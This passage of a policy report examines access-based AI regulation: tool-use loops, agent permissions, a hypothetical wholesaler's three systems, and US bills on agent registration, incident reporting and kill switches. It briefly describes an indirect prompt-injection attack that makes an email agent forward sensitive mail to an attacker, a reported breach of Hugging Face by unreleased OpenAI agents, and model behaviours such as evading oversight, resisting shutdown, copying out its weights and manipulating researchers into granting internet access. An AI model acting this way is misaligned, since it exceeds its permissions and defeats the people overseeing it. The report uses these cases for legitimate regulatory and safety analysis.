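# Regulating AI systems by their power to act: duties to report consequential access and to install guardrails

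## How does an AI system get the power to act, and who grants it?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages. Most agents today are built around a large language model, the same kind of program that answers questions in a chatbot. A chatbot returns text to a reader, but people may connect an agent to a mailbox, a customer database or a bank account and give it the passwords to use them. Some proposals for regulating AI would base a company's legal duties on what its system can act on, whatever the size or cost of the model.

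A notification duty would require a company to tell a government body about an AI system before or after putting it to use. A duty to install guardrails would require the company to limit the system's actions, for example by restricting its credentials, requiring a person to approve certain steps, keeping logs or building in a way to shut it down. Both duties would apply to systems with consequential access, meaning systems that can take actions with serious or irreversible effects, such as making payments, running code on live systems or controlling equipment. Whether rules like these can work depends a good deal on where in the software an action happens and who controls that point.

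### From text to action

A language model on its own produces only text. As *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes, such a model lists the steps, and the user opens the calendar, sends the email and updates the customer record by hand. With tools, software does that work. A tool is a function the system can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling* gives examples ranging from looking up the weather to issuing a refund for a lost order.

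Take the refund. A customer writes to a shop's support agent about a parcel that never came, and the following happens:

1. The shop's application sends the model the customer's message together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool needs.
2. The model outputs either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is a short structured block that names the refund tool and fills in its inputs.
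3. The application reads the block and runs the matching code, which contacts the shop's payment system.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before.
5. The model outputs a final reply or another tool call. If it outputs another call, the application goes back to step 3.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for its Claude models, describes the same loop and says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of the tool and the result of each call, but not the tool's code. So every action passes through ordinary software between steps 2 and 3, and whoever writes that software can record the call, refuse it or hold it until a person has reviewed it.

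That software does not always belong to the company using the model. Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a few other tools on its own servers, and one request can set off several searches or code runs before the customer's application gets anything back. Checks on those operations therefore belong in Anthropic's own systems.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises part of this loop: how an application learns which tools exist and how it runs one. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 as an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) page describes a host, which is the application holding the conversation with the model, and servers, which are usually small programs offering one or more tools each. The host opens a separate connection, called a client, to every server. It requests each server's list of tools and passes the entries to the model.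 When the model outputs a call, the client forwards it to the right server, which carries it out. Servers receive only the information they need. The full conversation stays with the host, which also enforces security policy and handles the user's consent.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, the list of tools a server offers may change over time and may differ according to the caller's credentials. An agent can therefore gain powers after its builder has finished work on it, if someone else's server adds a tool and the host passes it along. The specification recommends but does not require a "human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations", and it leaves the design of the user's controls to each application, so a builder can follow the protocol and still ship an agent that acts without consulting anyone.

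### Action space, autonomy and capability

People who call an agent "powerful" may mean its action space, its autonomy or the capability of its model, and they often don't say which. Its action space is the set of actions it can take, which depends mostly on its tools, credentials and permissions. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. The capability of the model is how well it performs the tasks it attempts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes a similar distinction between action space, which it links to tools and the permissions on them, and autonomy, which it links to the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement.

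Credentials deserve as much attention as tools. Stein (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive in *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study. ChatGPT can reach the files through a dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it, through a browser tool if the user provides a Google login, or through a code tool if the user supplies access tokens. A rule that listed only "file access tools" would cover only the first route.

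*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its action space. It gives the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with no one watching, which has a great deal of autonomy and almost no action space. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for its user's feedback has a large action space but little autonomy. Feng and colleagues argue that designers choose how autonomous an agent is, and they grade autonomy by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate this by describing one agent at the different grades, with the same model, tools and task.

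In real products, each property has changed independently of the others. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gained autonomy in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would stop asking the user to approve individual actions and would send each tool call through an automated check instead. The change required no new model or tools.

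A single database setting can change an AI system's action space. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, compiles a widely used list of security risks. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, describes a tool that is meant only to read data but logs in with an account that can also insert, update and delete it. Narrowing the account's rights shrinks the action space without changing the model or its supervision. A builder who swaps in a newer model but keeps the same tools and approval rules changes only the system's capability. Stein contrasts customer-service agents built on older models such as GPT-4, which typically handle simple requests, with research agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which keep track of long projects.

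This separation holds well for narrow tools. A better model with a refund tool makes better decisions about refunds but can't do anything else with it. The separation is weaker for general-purpose tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, which allow an unconstrained range of actions. IMDA observes that an agent controlling a computer and browser can take any action a person could take with them. What such an agent can do in practice depends on what its model knows how to do, so a model upgrade can expand the agent's effective reach even if its tools and permissions stay the same.

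### Who decides

Five kinds of organisation help give an AI system the power to act. The model developer trains the model. The agent builder writes the software around it, including the instructions, the list of tools and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. The deployer puts the agent to use in its own business or for customers. The tool provider runs the service the agent acts on, such as a bank, an email company or an MCP server. The cloud host supplies the machines.

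The division of decisions between them usually looks like this:

| Actor | Tools | Credentials | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model to make tool calls; may run some tools itself | Controls access to the model | None, unless it also builds the agent |
| Agent builder | Writes the list of tools the model receives | Decides how the agent stores and uses them | Sets the default |
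| Deployer | Switches tools on or off and may add its own | Issues them from its own accounts | Tightens or loosens the default |
| Tool provider | Decides what each tool does | Decides what each credential opens | Can require its own confirmation |
| Cloud host | Supplies the machines the tools run on | Issues keys to those machines | Usually none |

The agent builder first chooses which tools an agent can use. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a kit for building agents on Claude Code's software, which lets the builder control tools, permissions and spending limits. But the builder's choice of tools is rarely final, because a deployer or an individual user can often connect more services later, as in the Google Drive example.

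An agent gets its credentials from whoever holds the account. IMDA suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. The tool provider then decides what each credential allows. OWASP recommends checking permissions in the system that receives the request, rather than relying on the model to judge whether an action is allowed. This is sound advice because a check in a bank's software, for example, still works when the model has gone wrong or an attacker has tricked it.

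Approval settings involve the most parties. In Claude Code, Anthropic sets the default mode, and an administrator can fix a different one for a whole organisation or turn off auto mode. Within those limits, a user can switch modes with a keystroke. Cloud hosts can also be involved. Anthropic at first kept auto mode optional on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms, and planned to work with those partners to make it the default.

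One company can also fill several roles. Anthropic develops models, builds Claude Code and provides its own search and code tools. This overlap makes the word "developer" ambiguous. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it both for those who train the model and for those who build the rest of the system. That is reasonable in a research paper but would be a problem in a statute, because a duty on "the developer" to report consequential access could fall on a firm that trained a model and doesn't know what a customer later connected to it. The paper also notes that agents on the same underlying system can have different tools, and that the deployer can generally see everything an agent outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service.

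### One model, three systems

Suppose a mid-sized wholesaler licenses one model and uses it in three ways.

System A summarises documents. An employee pastes in a contract and gets back a page of text. It has no tools, and Anthropic lists summarisation among the jobs that do not need any. A bad summary may still lead someone to sign a bad contract, but a person has to sign it. If the wholesaler ran System A unattended every night over ten thousand contracts, it would have more autonomy, but its action space would still be zero.

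System B is an assistant that can search, read and send an employee's email. OWASP describes a similar app that summarises incoming mail but uses an off-the-shelf tool that can also send it. In OWASP's example, an attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The model then searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP offers three remedies: a tool that can only read mail, a login with read-only rights, or a rule that the user must personally press "send" on every draft. The first two would shrink the action space and the third would lower autonomy, all without changing the model. System B, the wholesaler's assistant, is meant to send mail, so it can't use the read-only options and its protection depends mainly on the employee pressing "send". Limiting how many messages it can send per hour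 would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

System C maintains the wholesaler's servers and buys its supplies. It has a payment account and a code shell, a tool that runs any command typed into a computer. System C has two tools and System B has three, but the number of tools is a poor measure of what a system can reach. In OWASP's example, a developer who gives an agent a shell so that it can write a file also gives it every other command the shell accepts. The risk depends on where the shell runs. A destructive command does little damage in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to other systems. On a live server with stored passwords, the same shell may give the agent access to the customer database and to other companies' systems.

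Several parties gave System C its power to act. The agent builder included the shell. The wholesaler's finance department issued the payment credentials and could have limited them. The payment company decides which transfers those credentials permit. An administrator at the wholesaler chose whether a person sees every payment, only those above a set amount, or none. The model developer may not have known about any of these decisions.

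### The alternative triggers

Lawmakers and AI companies can instead use compute or capability thresholds to decide which systems warrant special duties. A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at an amount of computation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a chip performs. A developer can estimate this amount before training begins. A capability threshold is a trigger set at what a model can do in tests, such as finding security holes or carrying out long tasks unaided. Companies use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Anthropic's policy, as Feng and colleagues reported in 2025, classed systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing "significantly higher risk". Compute thresholds and capability tests of the bare model would both treat Systems A, B and C alike, because they assess only the model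 the three share. Testers could distinguish the systems only by examining each one after someone had built it and connected its tools. An access-based rule, whose duties depend on what a system can act on, would exclude System A and cover System C, and its drafters would have to decide whether to cover System B.

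## What would the proposals make developers report, and to whom?

In September 2026, no general US law required AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their systems. According to a CNA explainer from that month, a company that found such behaviour during testing might have no clear duty to make it public unless the discovery involved a data breach, harm to investors or consumers, or an industry reporting rule. Several proposals would add reporting duties, some before an agent goes into use and others after something has gone wrong. Few cover the case where someone gives an agent already in use a new tool or a higher spending limit.

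### Before an agent goes into use

*AI Agents* (2025), from the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, comes closest to proposing an access-based rule. It recommended that Congress create an "Autonomy Passport". Before releasing an agent with advanced capabilities such as handling money, controlling devices or running code, a company would have to register it in a federal system. The entry would record what the agent can do, where it can operate, how the company tested it and whom to contact in an emergency.

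Registration would come with guardrails limiting the agent to pre-approved actions. A qualified person, such as a physician, compliance officer or grid engineer, would first have to approve any recommended action that could endanger life, move a large sum or alter critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks in the US, could quickly suspend an agent that caused problems.

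An earlier proposal from the Center used test results as the trigger, such as a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues cite it in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford critique of AI regulation. The Passport's trigger is instead what the system can act on, which is a better guide to the damage it could do.

But the duty begins when a company releases an agent, which leaves out some important cases. System C is the wholesaler's agent with a payment account and a code shell. The wholesaler assembles it from a licensed model and uses it only in-house, so it isn't clear that anyone "releases" it. AI laboratories' unreleased agents raise the same problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not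 released, so a register of released agents would not have listed them.

Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, responded to that breach in Common Dreams in September 2026. He called on Congress to tie safeguards to authority, by which he means much the same as access. An assistant that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent that can log in to live systems, run code, make purchases, change infrastructure or contact outside systems on its own would need isolated environments, limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, strict logs, rate limits and a reliable way to shut it down. Because these duties would depend on an agent's authority, they could cover an unreleased model or an agent built in-house. Tsipursky doesn't propose a register, and companies would report to a regulator only after a serious incident.

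Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed registration for a narrower purpose. Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that Warner's AI AGENT Act, released as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, is a consumer-protection measure. The Act covers "custodial user agents", software that a person authorises to act for them on a large online platform, for example to shop or change account settings. Platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to give these agents access. Goodman compares this requirement to a 1968 ruling that made telephone companies accept other firms' equipment on their networks.

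Under the draft bill described in Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*, an agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it meets the terms, and the FTC or an approved certifier would evaluate that statement within 180 days. The provider would owe its users loyalty and care, could use their data only for the service they asked for, and would have to keep a real-time record of the agent's actions. A provider that broke these duties could lose its registration, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers.

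CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) called this a federal registry of trusted AI agents. "Trusted" is too strong, since an agent could apparently operate for months based only on its provider's claims. Goodman also doubts that even cooperative providers can fully control their agents' behavior. Still, the draft gives companies a reason to register, because they must register to reach the platforms' customers.

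The draft would do little about System C. The agent's shell runs on the wholesaler's own servers, which are not part of a consumer platform. The agent's purchases might fall under the draft, but only if the wholesaler bought from a platform of that size and the law counted a business as a user.

Academic proposals describe a register's contents in more detail. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that borrows from company registration. An agent registered at the basic level would receive a unique identifier. The standard level would also record the agent's function, the deployer responsible for it, its data permissions and its degree of autonomy, and deployers would gain legal protections in return. Feng and colleagues instead propose that a third-party body issue certificates of autonomy to agent developers.

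### When access changes

A company's notice about an agent may be out of date within months, because the agent's tools, accounts and approval settings can change without a new release. The Center for AI Policy proposes a register that tracks what each agent can do, but the summary of its recommendations includes no deadline for reporting changes.

The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to dealing with this, though it would keep the information inside the company. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) announced it in September 2026. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year to write standards for using agents securely. The bill calls for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" and for tamper-proof logs of their actions. The standards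 would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent". The comparison overstates what the bill requires, since drivers must have a licence but most companies could ignore the standards. But the sponsors are right that employees, outside vendors and third-party software can all bring agents onto a network without the organisation's knowledge. An inventory addresses this problem, and a company has to know about its agents before it can report them.

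If Congress did create a notification duty, a company could compare its current inventory with its last filing and report the differences. It shouldn't have to report all of them, because a regulator notified of every new tool would soon have more notices than it could read. Guha and colleagues raise a similar question about licences for AI models, where regulators would have to decide which updates are big enough to require a new application. One reasonable rule would require notice of new categories of consequential access and of looser limits. A company would then report giving an agent its first payment credential or removing human approval, but not adding a weather service that the agent can only read.

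### After an incident

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is the bill in Congress on reporting dangerous behaviour. The House referred the bill, H.R. 9477, to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June 2026 (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The case for the bill, as given in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, is that the government has no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced AI system.

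The Secretary of Commerce would first use "capability or other thresholds" to decide which models and developers the law covers. A developer would then have seven days to file a report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that any of these had occurred:

- The model's behaviour showed an attempt to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to tools, systems or privileges.
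- Someone stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or came credibly close, or the model tried to copy them out itself.
- The model showed capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- The model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for national security or public safety.
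- One of these harms was likely, and only luck or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it.

Each report would describe the incident, when the developer discovered it, any suspected attacker or failed safeguard, and the implications for security or safety. The developer would have to send more information as it emerged. Commerce would inform congressional leaders within 48 hours if the risk was imminent or ongoing. A violation could cost up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offence.

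The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach if Commerce had designated the model involved. Its duties also apply to unreleased models and cover unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour that appears solely in a test designed to provoke it, but only if the model isn't in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. An attack on another company's servers would be hard to fit into that exemption.

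The bill would miss many ordinary accidents, though. Suppose System C misreads an instruction and deletes the wholesaler's customer database. The wholesaler would have no duty to report, because the bill applies to companies that train a covered model or substantially modify one, for example by changing its weights. Connecting a payment account or a code shell doesn't change the weights. The model developer might have no duty either, since a careless deletion isn't an attempt to evade oversight, and the developer may never hear about the accident.

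The bill's list of required contents also omits the agent's tools and permissions, although the Secretary could add them. Tsipursky's proposal would give a regulator much more information about access, because it would require enough evidence for independent investigators to reconstruct what the system did, which permissions it had, which safeguards failed and what changed afterwards.

Developers would get legal protection in return for reporting. No government could use a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still act on a report to prevent harm, and people could still sue over an incident if they found independent evidence. These terms should make companies more candid, but they would also stop an agency from requiring a developer to install better guardrails on the basis of its own report.

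Other House bills set different deadlines and thresholds. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drafted in July, concerns the catastrophic risks of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that it would cut the time for reporting an incident from 15 days in an earlier proposal to 72 hours, and that three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident require no actual harm. The bill would also create a public registry of large frontier developers and require them to disclose who owns them. The registry would show who builds powerful models but not which agents have payment credentials. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a separate bipartisan bill would require safety reports before new frontier models go into use and accident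 reports to a centre in the Commerce Department, with penalties of $1 million per violation.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with the Democrat Ted Lieu in July 2026, would require developers to report incidents and to build in a way to slow or stop a model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. As Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the Department of Homeland Security could issue emergency orders through CISA, starting with measures such as restricting access or disabling one capability. But the bill would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, are offered to outside users, and earn the company at least $500 million a year. An unreleased research model would seem to be exempt, even though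 such a model prompted the bill.

House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary alternative in which NIST would collect reports of AI flaws and failures in a national database.

### Rules that depend on the model

Some proposals regulate the model or its developer, regardless of the tools connected to the model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that Sanders wants a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence. Such a ban would not require a register of tools and permissions, and it would not affect any of the wholesaler's three systems unless the model they share surpassed human cognition and performance. Tsipursky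 sympathises with the bill but argues that Congress can regulate the powers people already give agents without first agreeing on what superintelligence means.

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell took a similar approach in *Science* in 2024 to long-term planning agents, systems that could pursue a goal over a long period. They argued that governments should bar developers from building sufficiently capable ones and strictly control the resources needed to make them. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed tiers based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. Duties would rise from registration to government approval as a system became strong in more of these. A simple program might rank low on all three even if it had a bank login and could empty the account.

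Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release and after substantial modifications, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

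Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic has lobbied for a bill under which independent evaluators would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The department would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge, who could halt the model's release. Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework on 1 October that would require AI companies to obtain a public charter, much as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) says that high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, and that executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Neither proposal uses an agent's access to trigger its requirements, and nor does the American AI Security Act.

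Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

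The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Contents | Safeguards | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy Passport | Release of an agent that can, for example, handle money, control devices or run code | Company to a federal register | Actions, places of operation, tests, emergency contact | Pre-approved actions; professional approval of high-stakes steps | CISA can suspend the agent |
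| Tsipursky's proposal | Authority given to an agent; reports only after serious incidents | Company to a regulator | Actions, permissions, failed safeguards, later changes | Isolation, limited credentials, approval, logs, rate limits, shutdown | None specified |
| AI AGENT Act draft | Agent acts for a user on a large platform | Agent provider to the FTC | Provider's statement that it meets the terms | Loyalty, care, data limits, records of actions | Loss of registration and platform access |
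| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents on an organisation's network | No filing; organisation keeps an inventory | Agents present and logs of their actions | NIST standards | Voluntary for most; pressure on federal contractors |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed behaviour, theft or capability involving a designated model | Model developer to Commerce | Incident, date, suspected cause, implications | Reporting only | Up to $2 million for each day of a violation |
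| AI Kill Switch Act | Costly, high-revenue system; orders follow an incident | Company to the federal government | Incidents | Ability to slow, restrict or stop the model | Emergency orders |
| American AI Security Act | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | Model developer to the NSA | Model access, training, tests, deployment plans | NSA recommendations | Deployment generally waits |
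| Sanders-Casar bill | System surpasses human cognition and performance | No notice; a ban | None | None | Prison, under Sanders's proposal |

### A notice for System C

None of these texts includes a form the wholesaler could fill in. The specimen below combines the information in the Autonomy Passport with Werbach's standard registration and adds the limits on each credential. The amounts are made up.

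| Item | Entry | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible company | The wholesaler, as deployer; it also names the agent builder and model developer | Wholesaler |
| Function | Maintains 14 live servers and buys packing supplies | Wholesaler |
| Tools | Code shell; payment account | Agent builder and wholesaler |
| Limits on the shell | Administrator rights on all 14 servers; no login for the backup system | Wholesaler's IT department |
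| Limits on payments | Approved suppliers only; $2,000 per payment and $10,000 per week | Finance department and payment company |
| Other systems within reach | Customer database, through passwords stored on two servers | IT department, if it has checked |
| Human approval | Required for payments above $500 and for commands that delete data | Administrator |
| Testing | Three weeks on copies of the servers, with dummy payments | Agent builder and wholesaler |
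| Logs and shutdown | Separate log that the agent can't edit; an administrator can revoke both credentials | IT department |
| Emergency contact | Duty administrator, by telephone at any hour | Wholesaler |

The model developer could fill in very little of this form. For a system like this one, a statute would work better if it required the deployer to file the notice and the agent builder to supply what it knows.

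The entry on other systems within reach is the hardest to complete and probably the most useful. A list of tools wouldn't show that the shell gives access to the customer database. The wholesaler would learn this only by searching its own servers for stored passwords, and some of the benefit of a notice may come from prompting that search.

Later filings could be much shorter. If the administrator raised the approval limit from $500 to $2,000, System C could make any payment its account allows without consulting a person. A notice of changed access would give the registration number, the date, the old and new limits and the name of whoever approved the change. The wholesaler could file it before the change took effect or within a few days afterwards. Advance notice would give a regulator time to object, but it would delay urgent repairs if the change concerned the shell. A sensible compromise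 would require advance notice of a new category of access and prompt notice after a change to a limit.

If System C then paid a fraudulent supplier, the wholesaler would file an incident report. The report would include the log and state which permissions the agent had at the time, whether anyone had approved the payment and what the company had since changed. The regulator could compare this with the earlier notices and see whether the higher limit had contributed to the loss.

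### Would the notices be worth collecting?

The argument for reporting starts from the fact that companies know far more about their AI systems than governments do. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that better information would alert people to new risks, push developers towards safer practices and help policymakers write rules that fit the technology. They propose that developers report planned training runs, current and expected uses, safety tests, incidents, near misses and safeguards.

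Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, governments would receive everything. Other developers and independent experts would see only the material on risks, harms and safeguards, and developers would have to contribute to receive it. This would protect commercial secrets and reward participation. Kolt and colleagues admit that the boundary is hard to draw, since a technique for controlling a model can be both a safeguard and a valuable trade secret. They also rely mostly on comparisons with aviation, healthcare and finance, so they give good reasons to expect AI reporting to help but little direct evidence that it does.

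Guha and colleagues are more sceptical, objecting that mandatory disclosure may require information nobody can collect and that agencies often lack the expertise to check what they receive. They also argue that the criteria for registering models, whether capability, size or field of use, may not track risk. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and a model below the threshold for registration may cross it once someone connects it to other software.

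An access-based register would avoid part of this problem, because the connection to other software triggers the duty. Tsipursky writes that a system "either can or cannot reach a protected database". This is true of a database login but less convincing for System C's shell, where the wholesaler itself might not know whether the system can reach one.

The number of registrations would be a bigger problem for agents than for models. Guha and colleagues worried that regulators couldn't cope if even a small share of the 120,000 models then on Hugging Face had to register. One model can power thousands of agents with different tools, and each might need its own entry. Regulators can handle a large register by giving most entries little attention. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, makes all medical device manufacturers register but reserves its strictest checks for riskier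 devices. Regulators could treat agents the same way, provided the filing threshold excluded systems with no consequential access, such as System A.

Guha and colleagues also worry about enforcement. They cite a study of clinical trials, whose sponsors must record results in a federal database. Almost 55% of the trials it sampled violated the reporting requirements. Late reporting could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them. Trial results take more work to prepare than a one-page notice, so developers of agents might comply more often. But the study shows that a large fine achieves little if the agency won't impose it, which is also true of the $2 million penalty in the AI Incident Reporting Act.

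Companies may also redesign their products to escape a rule. Guha and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, which designed slower chips that fell below the performance threshold in US export controls. They add that avoidance sometimes serves the regulator's purpose, and access-based rules could benefit from this more than most. If the wholesaler takes away System C's payment account to avoid filing a notice, the agent can no longer misspend money. But if the wholesaler moves the account to a second agent that takes instructions from System C, it avoids the rule and the risk remains. To prevent this, a statute would have to treat linked agents as one system.

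Guha and colleagues accept that registers can have benefits. Registration gives each system a name, so regulators can tell whether two incident reports concern the same system and know whom to contact. Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements took effect. They think registration is most useful when it informs a specific government decision. Suspending an agent under CISA's proposed power would be such a decision, since CISA would need to know which agents were running and whom to call.

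They also worry that heavy requirements could favour large companies and slow the independent researchers who supply much of what the public knows about AI models. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, wants policymakers to gather evidence from trials of new agents, supervised by regulators, before writing prescriptive rules. A short notice from developers would provide some of that evidence. A duty to act only within pre-approved limits is far more burdensome for a company, particularly if the government must approve the limits.

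In that case registration would turn into licensing, which Guha and colleagues consider even harder. A licensing agency needs standards that a product must meet before release, and general-purpose models have too many uses for one set of standards to cover. Knowing an agent's tools and task makes it easier to set standards, because a regulator could write rules for agents that pay suppliers without covering every use of the underlying model. The regulator would still have to decide when a change required a new licence.

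No single agency has authority over all uses of AI, and the proposals would send information to Commerce, the FTC or the NSA. Kolt and colleagues suggest that different bodies could receive different material, as long as each can keep it secure, understand it and act on it independently. CISA would want to know about System C's shell, while a financial regulator might want to know about its payment account. If they shared one filing, the wholesaler would not have to report twice. The choice of recipient also depends on how it will use the notices. R Street, a think tank, sees CISA's role as sharing information and providing security tools. Incident reports and a general picture of how companies use agents would be enough for that, but to suspend a particular agent, CISA would need a current entry for it.

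## Why regulate access to actions rather than computing power or capability?

System C can delete the wholesaler's customer database only if three conditions are met. Its model must know the commands, something must prompt the model to issue them (such as a misread instruction, an attacker's hidden message or a tendency to take shortcuts), and the agent must have a login that reaches the database. The argument for access-based rules is that the login is the only one of these the wholesaler can reliably remove, and it can do so the same day. It can't remove the model's knowledge of databases, and although it writes the agent's instructions, it can't guarantee that the model will follow them.

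### Ability, tendency and access

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a model's capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do) as jointly contributing to risk. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) add a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world. Affordances include tools and credentials, as well as looser guardrails and more users.

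Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to separate three senses of what a system "can" do:

- Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do if someone gave it any affordances at all.
- Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present affordances to get more.

They give the example of GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could do so if it had a browser and found an online calculator. Access also determines what the wholesaler's systems can do, with higher stakes. All three use the same model, which has the knowledge needed to export a database but no way to do so in System A. In System C, the agent could export one because it can use its shell to find the passwords stored on two of the servers.

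Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) approach the same point in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* through "directness of impact", or how far a system's actions affect the world without a person stepping in. They list it as one of four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, along with how much the system works out for itself, how strongly it pursues a measurable objective and how far ahead it plans. Directness depends on both access and autonomy. System A has little direct impact because an employee reads each summary, while System C has a lot because it can make payments of up to $500 without approval.

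Access is also easier to establish than capability or propensity. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a test can show that a system has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Propensities are even harder to establish, because testers would have to observe the system in a representative sample of the settings it might encounter. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) conclude that policymakers should for now focus on where people deploy a system, what it can affect and what it has permission to do. They recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

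This is a good practical argument, but it is based on analysis rather than evidence that access limits have reduced harm. The two papers also aren't independent of each other, since both come from Apollo Research, a London AI safety group, and Stix worked on both.

Access also isn't fully separate from capability. Sharkey and colleagues describe a very capable system that can reach the outside world only through a terminal for talking to researchers, but might manipulate them into connecting it to the internet. They also expect highly capable systems to be more likely targets for theft and better able to copy themselves to outside computers, so high capability and wide access may increasingly occur together. Stix and colleagues similarly worry that users may not understand what access they are granting. As models become more capable, regulators can rely less on a list of the access people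 meant to give them.

### Why training compute tracks risk less well

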